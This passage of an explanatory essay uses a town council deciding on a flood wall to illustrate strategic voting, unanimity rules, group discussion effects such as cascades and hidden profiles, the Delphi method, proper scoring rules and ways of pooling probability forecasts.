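So far, every member has voted for whatever their own clue suggests, which theorists call sincere voting. Austen-Smith and Banks (1996), in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, showed that this often isn't rational, even when members have a common interest.

Under majority rule, a member's vote is pivotal, meaning that it changes the result, only when the other eight members split 4–4. A member who cares only about the result should therefore vote as if they had, and that split may itself be evidence. In the council's case it isn't, because four clues each way cancel out. The member's own clue then decides, so sincere voting is an equilibrium.

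But suppose the clues often give false alarms. Each points to a flood 90% of the time when one is coming, and 40% of the time when none is. A member with a flood clue, considering only that clue, puts the chance of a flood at 69%. But if the other eight have split 4–4, four of them have seen nothing alarming, which would be very unusual before a flood. The member should then put the chance at about 4% and vote against the wall.

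The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same problem in a nine-member jury, whose members might all vote to acquit a defendant they all believe is guilty. It also points out that each juror's reasoning assumes the others are voting sincerely, so the reasoning fails if they all reason the same way.

One remedy is to change the voting rule. If the council with the false alarms required seven votes to build, a member's vote would be pivotal only when the others split 6–2 in favor. Members would then do best to vote for the wall after a flood clue and against it after a reassuring one, so sincere voting would be an equilibrium again. The council's average error would fall to 4%, from 13% under sincere majority voting.

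### The case against unanimity

A badly chosen rule has the opposite effect. In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) applied this reasoning to juries that must be unanimous to convict. Their argument also applies to the council if we treat building the wall as conviction. The clues are again right 70% of the time, whichever choice is correct, and the wall needs $k$ of the nine votes.

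Members with a flood clue always vote for the wall. Let $m$ be the probability that a member with a "no flood" clue votes for it anyway. Each member then votes for the wall with probability $a=0.7+0.3m$ if a flood is coming, and $b=0.3+0.7m$ if it isn't. A member is pivotal when $k-1$ of the others vote for the wall and $9-k$ vote against. Each vote for the wall multiplies the odds of a flood by $a/b$. Each vote against multiplies them by $3/7$, since only members with a "no flood" clue ever vote against. A pivotal member with a "no flood" clue of their own is willing to vote either way only if the resulting odds are even:

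$$\left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{k-1}\left(\frac{3}{7}\right)^{9-k}\frac{3}{7}=1.$$

When five votes are enough, the equation has no solution, because $a/b$ is never more than $7/3$ and the left side therefore never exceeds $3/7$. Members with a "no flood" clue then always vote against the wall. When seven votes are needed, $a/b$ must be $\sqrt{7/3}$, or 1.53, which gives $m=0.31$. When all nine are needed, $a/b$ must be the eighth root of $7/3$, or 1.11, and $m$ rises to 0.77.

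| Votes needed | Chance of voting against a "no flood" clue | Wall built, no flood coming | No wall, flood coming | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 9.9% | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| 7 | 0.31 | 11.1% | 27.7% | 19.4% |
| 9 | 0.77 | 20.0% | 48.0% | 34.0% |

In this equilibrium, requiring unanimity doubles the chance of a needless wall, although one would expect it to make both needless walls and convictions of innocent people less likely. A member with a reassuring clue reasons that their vote matters only if all eight colleagues vote to build, and that those eight votes outweigh the clue. Too many members reason this way and vote to build. Under unanimity, the chance of a needless wall rises from 14% with three members to 20% with nine, and approaches 23% in very large groups.

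The members have good reason to vote strategically. If they all voted sincerely under unanimity, they would almost never build a needless wall, but they would fail to build before 96% of floods, for an average error of 48%. Voting strategically lowers that to 34%. The error is still high because the unanimity rule discards most of the evidence however people vote.

The surprising result also depends on how jurors weigh convicting the innocent against acquitting the guilty. Suppose they would convict only if they were at least 90% sure of guilt. For nine jurors, the same kind of calculation gives a 3.5% chance of convicting an innocent defendant under majority rule and 0.5% under unanimity. The traditional defence of unanimity therefore holds for a small jury with this standard of proof, although the unanimous jury acquits about 85% of guilty defendants, compared with about 41% for the majority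 jury.

Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* defends the unanimity rule by considering mistrials and communication. In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model, one dissenting vote acquits the defendant, so a juror's vote matters only when everyone else votes to convict. If a split jury leads to a mistrial instead, it can also matter when everyone else votes to acquit. A juror with evidence of innocence should think the second case more likely, and so has good reason to vote sincerely. Real jurors also talk before they vote, and when Jacob Goeree and Leeat Yariv let experimental juries do so, the differences between voting rules shrank considerably. However, *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* cites a proof by Dekel and Piccione that the odd predictions about unanimity still hold when jurors simply vote one after another.

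### Do people vote this way?

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested the theory on groups of three and six people, who decided by majority or unanimity, with or without discussion first. Each participant had private information about which of two states, representing guilt and innocence, was true.

When conviction required a unanimous vote, a large fraction of participants voted to convict even when their own information indicated innocence, roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer predicted. For signals that are right 70% of the time, the predicted rate of such votes is 31% in a group of three and 65% in a group of six. Participants could vote this way without working out the equilibrium, as long as they noticed that a lone vote to acquit would overrule everyone else.

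The group decisions fitted the theory less well. When each member's signal is correct 70% of the time, the theory predicts that a group of six has a 19% chance of convicting an innocent defendant under unanimity, and a 7% chance if four votes are enough to convict. In the experiment, unanimity produced fewer wrongful convictions than majority rule.

Both findings can be true because small differences in how jurors vote compound when a verdict must be unanimous. A theory can therefore describe individual jurors fairly well and still be badly wrong about the jury. If six jurors vote to convict despite a signal of innocence 65% of the time, each votes to convict an innocent defendant 76% of the time, and all six do so 19% of the time. If they vote against the signal 50% of the time instead, those figures fall to 65% and under 8%. The chance of a wrongful conviction falls further if jurors with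 a signal of guilt occasionally vote to acquit.

There are other reasons to expect sincere voting in large electorates. *Sincere Voting in Large Elections* (Meirowitz and Acharya, 2015) added voters who receive no evidence, and found that in a large enough electorate those with evidence vote sincerely, provided the different types don't all vote the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that many people value voting honestly for its own sake, and that even a slight taste for honesty can outweigh a tiny chance of changing the result. That argument doesn't help a small council much, because each of the nine members has about a 14% chance of being pivotal if they all vote sincerely under majority rule.

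### Voting on the reasons or on the conclusion

A decision often rests on several facts, and then the council must choose what to vote on. Suppose everyone agrees that the wall is worth building only if a severe flood is coming and it would hold. Three members believe both claims, three believe only the first, and three believe only the second.

| Members | Is a flood coming? | Would the wall hold? | Build it? |
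|---|---|---|---|
| Three | yes | yes | yes |
| Three | yes | no | no |
| Three | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes, 6–3 | yes, 6–3 | no, 6–3 |

The council builds the wall if it votes on the two reasons and draws the conclusion that follows, but not if it votes directly on the wall. Each member is consistent, but a majority accepts each reason and a majority rejects the conclusion they imply. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. It resembles Condorcet's cycle, but with judgements about facts instead of preferences.

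Since the members want the same thing, the council can ask which procedure is right more often. If each member is independently right about each reason 70% of the time, the answer depends on what is actually true.

| What is true | Voting on the reasons | Voting on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Flood coming, wall would hold | 81% right | 48% right |
| Only one of the two | 91% right | 98% right |
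| Neither | 99% right | over 99% right |
| Average, if all four combinations are equally likely | 91% right | 86% right |

Voting on the conclusion does worst when the council should build the wall. A member then reaches the right conclusion only by being right about both reasons, which happens with probability $0.7\times0.7$, or 49%. Because this is below one half, a larger council would do even worse. But when only one of the two reasons is true, the council builds a useless wall about 2% of the time if it votes on the conclusion and about 9% of the time if it votes on the reasons. A council more worried about wasting money than about a flood could reasonably prefer to vote on the conclusion.

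The choice of method also depends on what the members are good at judging. They might know little about hydrology or engineering but have seen how similar walls turned out in similar towns. If that made each of them right 70% of the time about the wall itself, whatever the truth, a direct vote would be right 90% of the time, nearly as often as the vote on the reasons. If they were any better than that, the direct vote would probably be more accurate.

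Courts have to justify their verdicts as well as get them right, which is a further argument for voting on the reasons. Even then, the justification is less reliable than the verdict. In the council's example, voting on the reasons leads to the right decision 91% of the time, but the council is right about both reasons only 81% of the time, so about one in ten of its correct decisions rests on a mistake about at least one reason.

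## Does discussion make a group more accurate?

Suppose the council members now talk before they vote. They still want the same thing, so nobody has a reason to lie.

If each of nine members has one independent clue that is right 70% of the time, the group can do no better than count the clues, and a secret ballot already does that. Discussion can help only when the votes leave something out, such as how strong a member's evidence is, whether two members read the same report, or what led a member to their view. It can also do harm. Sunstein argued in 2006 that discussion often leads groups to false conclusions because of cascades, polarisation, and too much attention to what everyone already knows.

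### Cascades

Suppose the members speak in turn, and each says only "build" or "don't build". The first speaker follows their own clue. If the first two both say "build", the third can work out that both had flood clues. Even if the third member's own clue is reassuring, the odds of a flood are still 7 to 3, so they say "build" either way, and so does everyone after them. The last seven statements therefore add no information, even though every member reasons correctly. Economists call this an informational cascade.

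If the first two speakers disagree, their clues cancel and the next two start afresh. Overall, the council reaches the right answer 84% of the time, and adding members barely helps. A secret ballot would reach it 90% of the time. The council does worse because its members announce their conclusions. If they announced their clues instead, they would match the secret ballot's 90%.

People don't always follow this logic. In two laboratory experiments that Sunstein cites, 72% and 64% of participants followed Bayes' rule. Someone who sticks to their own clue gives later speakers information they can use. Sunstein also describes reputational cascades, in which members hide their doubts to avoid disapproval.

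### Hidden profiles

In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus tested whether groups share what their members know. Students in groups of four read about three candidates for student president, discussed them, and chose one. In some groups every member read all the information. In the others, the experimenters divided the best candidate's good points among the members, so that each saw only a few of them and another candidate looked better. The members of these groups could still have pooled all the information by talking. Among the fully informed groups, 83% chose the best candidate, compared with fewer than a quarter of the others.

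Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* gives a simple version with three judges and two candidates.

| | Known to all three judges | Known to one judge only | What each judge sees | All the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 3 faults | 6 merits, two per judge | 2 merits, 3 faults | 6 merits, 3 faults |
| Candidate B | 3 merits | 6 faults, two per judge | 3 merits, 2 faults | 3 merits, 6 faults |

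Each judge prefers B, although A is clearly better. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* describes a similar case, in which three jurors all know the same two incriminating facts and each also knows a different exonerating one. All three would vote guilty, but together they know three exonerating facts and only two incriminating ones.

Suppose the council faces a much more extreme case, in which all nine members have read two clues in the newspaper that point to a flood, and each also has a private clue that points the other way. From these three clues, each member puts the chance of a flood at 70%, and they vote unanimously for the wall. If they had pooled all eleven clues, they would have put the chance at about 0.3%.

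That case is contrived, but the problem is general. Suppose the council has two newspaper clues, each right 70% of the time, in addition to its nine private ones. Whenever the two newspaper clues agree, every member votes with them, and the private clues have no effect on the result. A sincere vote is then right 87% of the time, down from 90% before anyone read the paper. If the members pooled all eleven clues, they would be right 92% of the time, so discussion ought to help here.

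In experiments, discussion mostly fails to make up for information being split among a group's members. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, a meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies by Lu and colleagues found groups eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the full information. One reason is that a fact is more likely to come up when more members know it. If each of nine members has a 20% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to everyone comes up with probability $1-0.8^9$, or 87%, and a fact known to one member comes up 20% of the time. The gap is wider in larger groups, which tend to talk for longer and spend a greater share of the discussion on shared information, without necessarily hearing more of what only one member knows.

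### Polarisation

People who lean one way before a discussion tend to lean further that way after it. In a study by Sunstein and colleagues, for example, mock juries deciding punitive damages typically awarded more than their median member had favoured before talking.

Members whose independent clues agree should become more confident when they compare notes, so a move to a more extreme view isn't always a mistake. Polarisation is an error when members mistake agreement for new evidence, which is easy to do when they all have the same sources. Mercier and Landemore offer a psychological explanation in *Reasoning Is for Arguing*. They propose that people reason best when they produce and evaluate arguments in a debate. People who already agree have little reason to look for flaws in an argument.

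### Compared with what?

Estlund (2009), in *On Sunstein's Infotopia*, replied to the book in which Sunstein made the same case at greater length. Estlund mainly objects to Sunstein's choice of comparison, since Sunstein sometimes compares a group that has talked with the average of its members' separate answers, and sometimes with its best member. But a group usually doesn't know who its best member is, and it needs to know whether it would decide better with discussion or without it. On that test, Estlund thinks much of Sunstein's own evidence favours discussion. Groups did better than their average member on brainteasers, often beat even their best member in a game of economic strategy, and did very well at setting interest rates in a simulated economy. Discussion made no difference when they guessed the number of beans in a jar, but people have few reasons to offer each other for guesses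 of this kind, such as whether someone weighs 170 or 180 pounds.

Estlund also suspects that psychologists prefer to design experiments in which groups fail, since it is already well known that reasons sometimes persuade people. Hidden-profile experiments, which fit this description, show that groups are bad at recovering when evidence is split among their members in a misleading way, but they don't measure how often that happens outside the laboratory.

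In one study, groups were right 66% of the time after discussion, and individuals were right 62% of the time. Sunstein calls this a slight gain, while Estlund counts it as a clear win for discussion. Estlund claims too much, because by Estlund's own standard the group's result should be compared with a vote taken without discussion. If five people are each independently right 62% of the time, a majority of them will be right 72% of the time. Shared errors would lower that figure, so the study doesn't show whether discussion is more accurate than voting without it.

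### Seeing other people's numbers

The best-known experimental evidence against social influence comes from a 2011 study by Jan Lorenz and colleagues, which involved no discussion. According to Mercier and Claidière's *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?* (2021), groups of twelve estimated quantities such as the population of a city. Some participants then saw their group's average answer and could revise their own. Their individual answers improved but became less diverse.

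An identity connects the two effects. If $x_i$ is member $i$'s estimate, $\bar{x}$ the group's average and $\theta$ the truth, then

$$(\bar{x}-\theta)^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-\theta)^2-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2.$$

If a group's estimate is the average of its members' estimates, its squared error equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their estimates. Suppose three members predict flood heights of 1, 2 and 6 metres, and the true height is 4. Their average is 3, so the group's squared error is 1, while the members' average squared error is 5.7. Each member then sees the average and moves halfway towards it, to 2, 2.5 and 4.5 metres. The members' average squared error falls to 2.2, but the group's average is still 3, so its error hasn't changed.

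A loss of diversity doesn't by itself make the average less accurate, but it does make the group look more reliable than it is. A council that sees three similar estimates has less reason to worry about a flood of 6 metres. Similarly, *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* points out that crowds that start with a shared bias can end up agreeing on a value far from the truth. The average can also move closer to the truth or further from it, and *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* traces some of the conflicting results to differences in how the first estimates were spread.

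### Hearing other people's reasons

In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) asked an audience of 5,180 people eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, and gave them 20 seconds to answer each one alone. The audience then formed groups of five, which discussed four of the questions and had a minute to agree on each answer. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions again alone.

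The main comparison uses the 280 groups (1,400 people) that returned complete data. The average of four group answers had 49% less error than the average of all 1,400 first estimates. In a follow-up laboratory study of 100 people, the average of four group answers was also more accurate than the average of the whole audience of 5,180.

People's errors are correlated, so thousands of guesses are probably not much better than several dozen, and outperforming a crowd of thousands is less impressive than it sounds. More importantly, discussion reduced the error that people shared, which adding more guesses would not have done. A second chance to answer doesn't explain this, since the average improved by less than 3% on the questions that nobody discussed. The groups also didn't seem to be merging their guesses by some clever rule, since their answers were more accurate than those from any of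 seven rules that the researchers simulated, including the median and an average weighted by confidence. The laboratory participants said they had mostly shared arguments and reasoned together.

Opinions converged within each group, but the groups moved further apart. Navajas and colleagues liken this to polarisation, and it seems to support Sunstein. However, the groups erred in different directions, so their errors partly cancelled. Combining revised estimates that each came from a different group, rather than all the estimates from whole groups, cut the error by a further 26% on average.

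Mercier and Claidière studied discussion in groups of about 20 to 208 people at science fairs in eleven French cities. There were 33 groups, with 1,958 people in total, and each group worked on a single problem. Participants wrote down answers in silence for about five minutes, then talked to their neighbours for ten minutes while writing down an answer every minute.

One problem was a logic puzzle. Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at John, who is unmarried. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at John, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people say they can't tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married. Discussion raised the share of correct answers from 12% to 84%. On a problem about the price of a sweet, the share rose from 41% to 91%. Before discussion, only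 two of the thirteen groups given these problems had a correct majority, and afterwards all thirteen did.

The results were more mixed for facts that nobody could prove. When people estimated the number of lifts in the Empire State Building, the average improved slightly in all six groups. When they estimated the number of goals in the 2010 World Cup, the typical individual error nearly halved, from 96 to 52, but the average improved in only two groups and got worse in the other two. People had mainly dropped their wildest guesses, as in the example of the three flood heights.

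This experiment shows that a proof can spread across a large room through many small conversations. Each person could talk only to the eight or fewer people sitting around them, so the experiment doesn't quite show that a crowd of two hundred can hold a good discussion.

### Breaking the problem into parts

Neither experiment recorded what people said to each other. In *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano Charreau and colleagues (2026) moved the discussion to online chatrooms so that they could read it.

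In their first study, 500 people in groups of four answered eight estimation questions alone and then discussed four of them for five minutes each. The groups' agreed answers had an average error of 0.72 on a standardised scale, compared with 1.18 for the average of their members' first guesses. Ten trained readers then rated how much each group had combined its first guesses and how much it had broken the question into parts, a method associated with the physicist Enrico Fermi. One group estimated the number of steps inside the Buenos Aires Obelisk by reasoning that it was about 70 metres tall, like a 20-floor building, with 10 to 15 steps per floor. The group settled on 250, and the true number is 206.

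Groups that did more of this made smaller errors, and their members hadn't been better guessers to begin with. But the correlation was weak, at −0.20, and it weakened to −0.08 when the researchers left out the quarter of conversations on which the readers disagreed most.

The second study is better evidence because it assigned the methods at random. Sixty groups of four watched a short video that told them either to share and combine their first estimates or to split the problem into parts. The groups that split the problem had errors about a quarter of a standard deviation smaller ($p=0.04$). Their answers were more accurate than 73% of their members' first guesses, compared with 63% in the other groups.

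In the third study, all 160 participants learned to split problems into parts, but half worked in groups of four and half worked alone, typing their reasoning into an empty chatroom. Those in groups improved by 0.69 standard deviations, compared with 0.28 for those who worked alone. This comparison also addresses a weakness in the earlier experiments, which gave people more time for the questions they discussed. Phrases such as "too much" and "better" were much more common in the groups, which suggests that members were correcting each other's assumptions. Someone who doesn't know how many steps the Obelisk has may still notice that ten steps per floor is too few.

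The benefit of splitting a problem is modest, and Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues tested only numerical estimates. Still, a council can easily copy the method. It can split the question of whether the wall is needed into how often the river has passed a certain height, whether the new houses upstream have changed that, and how much water the old bank would hold back.

### When talking helps, and the Delphi method

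The biggest difference between the good results and the bad ones is whether members could check each other's reasons. Members could check a proof about the Linda problem completely, and an estimate of steps per floor fairly well. Lorenz's participants saw only a number, so they had no reasons to check.

Private first answers also seem to matter, since members who have already written down an answer can't simply copy the first speaker. But private answers aren't enough, because Lorenz's participants also answered privately first, and in a hidden profile the members' first opinions mislead them. A council would do better to have its members write down their evidence along with their conclusions, and to read all of it out before anyone argues for an option.

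The successful groups were mostly small, with four or five members, or consisted of neighbours talking within a larger room. None of these experiments isolated the effect of group size, so they are weaker evidence for keeping groups small. The evidence is clearer that if a larger body combines answers from several groups, those groups should work separately. Navajas and colleagues found that one or two group answers were no better than the average of the same people's first guesses, and that the advantage appeared with three. A council of nine could try three groups of three, although none of these studies tested groups that small.

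The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, combines several of these precautions. It usually goes as follows:

1. Each expert privately gives the organiser an estimate and the reasons for it.
2. The organiser sends everyone a summary of the estimates and reasons, without names.
3. The experts revise their estimates, and those who are still far from the rest explain why.
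4. After two or more rounds, when the estimates have stopped moving much, the organiser takes the median.

In a Delphi exercise, nobody speaks first, so a cascade can't start in the first round, and nobody knows which opinion is the chairman's. A fact that only one expert knows also reaches the others if that expert writes it down and the organiser passes it on. In 1999 Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments and found that Delphi was more accurate than a simple average of first estimates in twelve, less accurate in two, and tied in two. Compared with ordinary face-to-face groups, it was more accurate in five, less accurate in one, and tied in two.

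The method depends on sharing the reasons behind the estimates. If the organiser sends round only the median, the method turns into Lorenz's experiment. Agreement is also a poor sign of accuracy. In an early trial at RAND, experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a given amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and their last were within roughly a factor of two of each other, but nobody found out whether they were right.

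### Problem-solving and prediction

Landemore (2009), in *Majority Rule and the Wisdom of Crowds*, argues that discussion is suited to problem-solving, which includes defining the problem, gathering information and thinking of options, while majority rule is suited to predicting which option will turn out best. Landemore therefore recommends that groups discuss first and vote once no new ideas are coming up, since persuading everybody takes too long.

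Discussion can also make a group less accurate if it brings everyone to the same view, even the view of the group's best member. In an example that Landemore adapts from Lu Hong and Scott Page, three voters judge 16 possible presidential candidates. One looks only at social policy and is right about 10 of them. Another looks only at fiscal policy and is right about 14. The third considers both and is also right about 14. No two of them are wrong about the same candidate, so their majority is right about all 16. If discussion had led all three to adopt the method of one of the better judges, they would have been right about only 14. Landemore admits that the example is contrived, and real voters often make the same mistakes.

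Landemore's account explains why discussion did so well on the puzzle about Linda. It explains less well why discussion also improved estimates, which look more like predictions. The line between solving problems and making predictions is probably less sharp than Landemore suggests, because many estimates contain a problem to solve. For example, people can usefully argue about how many steps fit on a floor. Once they have settled that as well as they can, they may do better to write down separate final answers and average them. In Navajas and colleagues' experiment, averages of revised individual answers were on the whole more accurate than averages of group answers.

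### Deliberative Polls

All this evidence concerns questions with right answers. Deliberative Polls, devised by the political scientist James Fishkin, measure how discussion affects opinions about policy, which combine beliefs and preferences. The organisers survey a random sample of citizens and send them balanced briefing papers. The participants then meet, often for a weekend, to talk in small groups with moderators and to question experts. Afterwards they retake the survey.

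Opinions often change a good deal in deliberative polls. In eight polls about electricity in Texas between 1996 and 1998, the average share of participants willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%. Fishkin and colleagues have not found consistent polarisation in these groups, which they credit to the moderators and balanced materials. But before-and-after surveys can't separate the effect of discussion from the effect of reading the briefing papers. Willingness to pay is also a preference, so a change in it doesn't show that participants became more accurate.

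Discussion may also make it easier to combine preferences by voting. In 2013 Christian List, Robert Luskin, Fishkin and Iain McLean measured the share of participants in Deliberative Polls whose rankings were single-peaked along one common ordering of the options. That share tended to rise after discussion.

The council's cycle over the wall, buy-outs and doing nothing shows why this is useful. Three members ranked buy-outs first, doing nothing second and the wall last. Suppose discussion persuades them to see the question as how much to spend on protection, with the wall between the other two options. They still rank buy-outs first, but now rank the wall second. The wall then beats each of the other options by six votes to three, so the cycle is gone, although no member has changed their favourite.

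List and colleagues found larger increases on less prominent issues and among people who seemed to have learned more from the discussion. The increase should therefore be smaller for a council that has argued about its flood wall for twenty years.

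## How are forecasts elicited and pooled?

If members separately write down their final probabilities after a discussion, the council has to give them a reason to report what they really believe and choose a formula for combining their reports into one number.

### Scoring rules

Suppose a member believes that the chance of a flood this winter is $p$, and reports $q$. In spring the council charges the member a penalty of $(q-x)^2$, where $x$ is 1 if the flood came and 0 if it didn't. This is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950. The member's expected penalty is

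$$\begin{aligned}
&p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2\\
&=p-2pq+q^2\\
&=(q-p)^2+p(1-p).
\end{aligned}$$

The member can't change $p(1-p)$, and $(q-p)^2$ is zero only when $q=p$, so the true belief is the best report. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. A member who believes 70% expects a penalty of 0.21 for honesty, 0.25 for reporting 90% and 0.30 for reporting 100%. Small lies are cheap, though. Reporting 75% adds only 0.0025. (Some tournaments add up the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score.)

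A scoring rule can easily look fair without being proper. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, considers paying a weather forecaster the probability she assigned to the weather that occurred. If she believes there is a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain, her expected payment is 0.54 if she reports those probabilities and 0.70 if she reports that sun is certain.

The logarithmic score solves the problem by paying the member the logarithm of that probability, which is $\ln q$ if the flood comes and $\ln(1-q)$ if it doesn't. The expected score is $p\ln q+(1-p)\ln(1-q)$, whose slope, $p/q-(1-p)/(1-q)$, is zero only at $q=p$.

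The two scores differ most for rare events. If one member gives a flood a 1% chance and another gives it 0.1%, and the flood happens, their Brier penalties are nearly equal, at 0.980 and 0.998, but their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −6.9. A member who said 0% would have a logarithmic score of minus infinity. The scores can also rank forecasters differently when there are more than two outcomes. In an example from *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025), one person gives Brazil a 50% chance of winning a football match, a 30% chance of drawing and a 20% chance of losing, and another gives 55%, 45% and 0%. If Brazil wins, the first person has the better Brier score because they spread the remaining probability more evenly. The second has the better logarithmic score because it depends only on the probability given to the actual outcome.

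### Prizes, bonuses and delays

A proper score keeps people honest only if they want to maximize their expected score. If the council pays a bonus for beating some threshold, or a prize for coming first, its members want the best chance of winning the money, and misreporting their beliefs may improve that chance.

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example of how a prize for the best score can reward dishonest forecasts. One forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance, and the other believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, and so expects a 20% chance of winning. Reporting more than 90% would raise that chance to 80%, because the first forecaster would then win if the event happens. Real competitors do reason like this. The winner of a 2017 contest on the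 data-science platform Kaggle to predict college basketball games explained that he had modelled the other entries as well as the games, and then searched for the submission most likely to finish in the top five.

Forecasters who are behind in a tournament exaggerate their probabilities because they need luck to win, while those who are ahead have an incentive to be more cautious. When MacKay was leading a prediction tournament in York's mathematics department with a few games to go, he switched to more cautious probabilities to protect the lead. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) prove in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that such tactics can still help when there are many questions, contrary to what many forecasters assume. In their example, one forecaster knows the true probabilities and the others know nothing and say 50%. If the informed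 forecaster is far enough ahead, reporting a number halfway between the truth and 50% gives a better chance of winning than reporting the truth, however many questions there are. They also find that two contestants will be roughly honest if each is unsure enough about how good the other is.

No contest that picks its winner by a fixed rule can make honest reporting strictly the best strategy, so Witkowski and colleagues use a lottery. A forecaster's chance of winning rises with their own score and falls with the average score of the others. With two forecasters, the first wins with probability $(1+R_1-R_2)/2$, where each forecaster's score $R$ is 1 minus their Brier penalty. This makes honest reporting the best strategy, but the better forecaster often loses. If the forecasters report 80% and 90% and the event happens, the one who said 90% wins only 51.5% of the time. If the organiser holds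 a lottery for each of many independent events and gives the prize to whoever wins the most, the chance of picking the best forecaster approaches 100% as the number of events grows.

Some forecasting platforms have given forecasters bad incentives. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) found that Good Judgment Open's scoring rule wasn't proper and that Metaculus's prizes discouraged forecasters from sharing information.

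*Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) analyses a less obvious problem caused by delay. A question such as "will the river flood within thirty years?" may pay out next winter if the answer is yes, but only in thirty years if the answer is no. A member who values the later payment at half the earlier one gives twice as much weight to scoring well if the flood comes. If that member believes the probability of a flood is 30%, they do best to report 46%.

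### Two ways to average

The simplest forecast pool is the linear pool, a weighted average of the members' probabilities:

$$P=\sum_i w_i p_i,\qquad \sum_i w_i=1.$$

The logarithmic pool averages the logarithms of the odds instead, which amounts to taking the geometric mean of the odds:

$$\frac{P}{1-P}=\prod_i\left(\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{w_i}.$$

Neyman imagines a meteorologist with three equally good models of a hurricane, which give a 10%, 25% and 70% chance of a direct hit. The linear pool, which is the ordinary average, is 35%, and the logarithmic pool is 31%. The two pools differ more when one forecaster is very confident. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives the example of forecasts of 0.1% and 50%, which have a logarithmic pool of about 3% and a linear pool of 25%. If any member says 0%, the logarithmic pool is 0% whatever the others think.

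One clear advantage of the logarithmic pool is that a group can update by Bayes' rule before or after pooling and reach the same forecast. Suppose two council members put the chance of a flood at 10% and 50%, and then both hear a public clue that is right 70% of the time and points to a flood. If the council averages the original figures and then updates, it goes from 30% to 50%. If each member updates first, they reach 21% and 70%, and the average is 45%. The logarithmic pool avoids this discrepancy because multiplying everyone's odds by 7/3 also multiplies their geometric mean by 7/3.

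The linear pool's Brier penalty is never larger than the members' average penalty, by the same identity that related the error of an average estimate to the spread of the estimates. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, also show that averaging is exactly right when the reports describe alternative cases and only one of them applies. If one engineer's forecast assumes that a new dam upstream will go ahead, another's assumes that it won't, and the two cases are equally likely, the council should average the forecasts.

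### Three forecasters who all say 70%

If three members each put the chance of a flood at 70%, both pools give 70%. Whether that is the right forecast for the group depends on information beyond their three estimates.

If three forecasters each say 70% after reading the same engineer's report, the pooled forecast should be 70%, and multiplying their odds would count that report three times. If they started at 50% and each saw a separate, independent clue, the combined odds are $(7/3)^3$ and the pooled forecast should be 93%, as it was when nine clues split six to three. Averaging their forecasts in this second case would lose most of their combined information.

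The starting point matters as well. If $n$ members share prior odds $O_0$, have independent evidence and report odds $o_i$, the correct combined odds are

$$O=O_0\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{o_i}{O_0}.$$

Dividing by $O_0$ leaves only the evidence each member has added. Suppose floods are so common in this town that everyone starts at 90%. A member who says 70% has seen something reassuring, and three independent reassuring clues bring the chance down to 14%. So when three members each report 70%, the right pooled forecast can be 14%, 70% or 93%, and no formula that uses only the reports can be right every time.

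Tammet and colleagues prove that for two reports, averaging, geometric pooling and multiplying the odds always agree about whether the result is above 50%. A council that checks only how often its pooled forecasts fall on the right side of 50% could therefore fail to notice that it is using the wrong formula. But the council in the earlier example wanted to build once the chance of a flood passed 20%. If two members say 30%, the average is 30% and the council builds. If their evidence is independent and they started at 50%, the correct figure is 16% and the council shouldn't build.

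### Extremising and track records

Members usually share some evidence but not all of it, so the best answer tends to lie between the average and the product. Extremising moves an average away from 50% by raising its odds to a power $a$ greater than 1:

$$\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}=\left(\frac{\bar p}{1-\bar p}\right)^{a}.$$

For the three members at 70%, $a=1$ keeps the pooled forecast at 70% and $a=3$ raises it to the full 93%. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) shows that the best pooling method shifts smoothly from averaging towards strong extremising as the members' information overlaps less.

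Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me Why*, derive how far to go in one tractable case. They assume normally distributed evidence and the same overlap $\rho$ between every pair of experts. With a prior of 50%, the correct pool of $n$ reports gives each one's log-odds a weight of $1/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ and adds them up. That is the same as extremising the logarithmic pool with

$$a=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho},$$

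which is the number of independent estimates that a group with correlated errors is worth. If the three members share half their evidence, $a$ is 1.5 and the answer is 78%.

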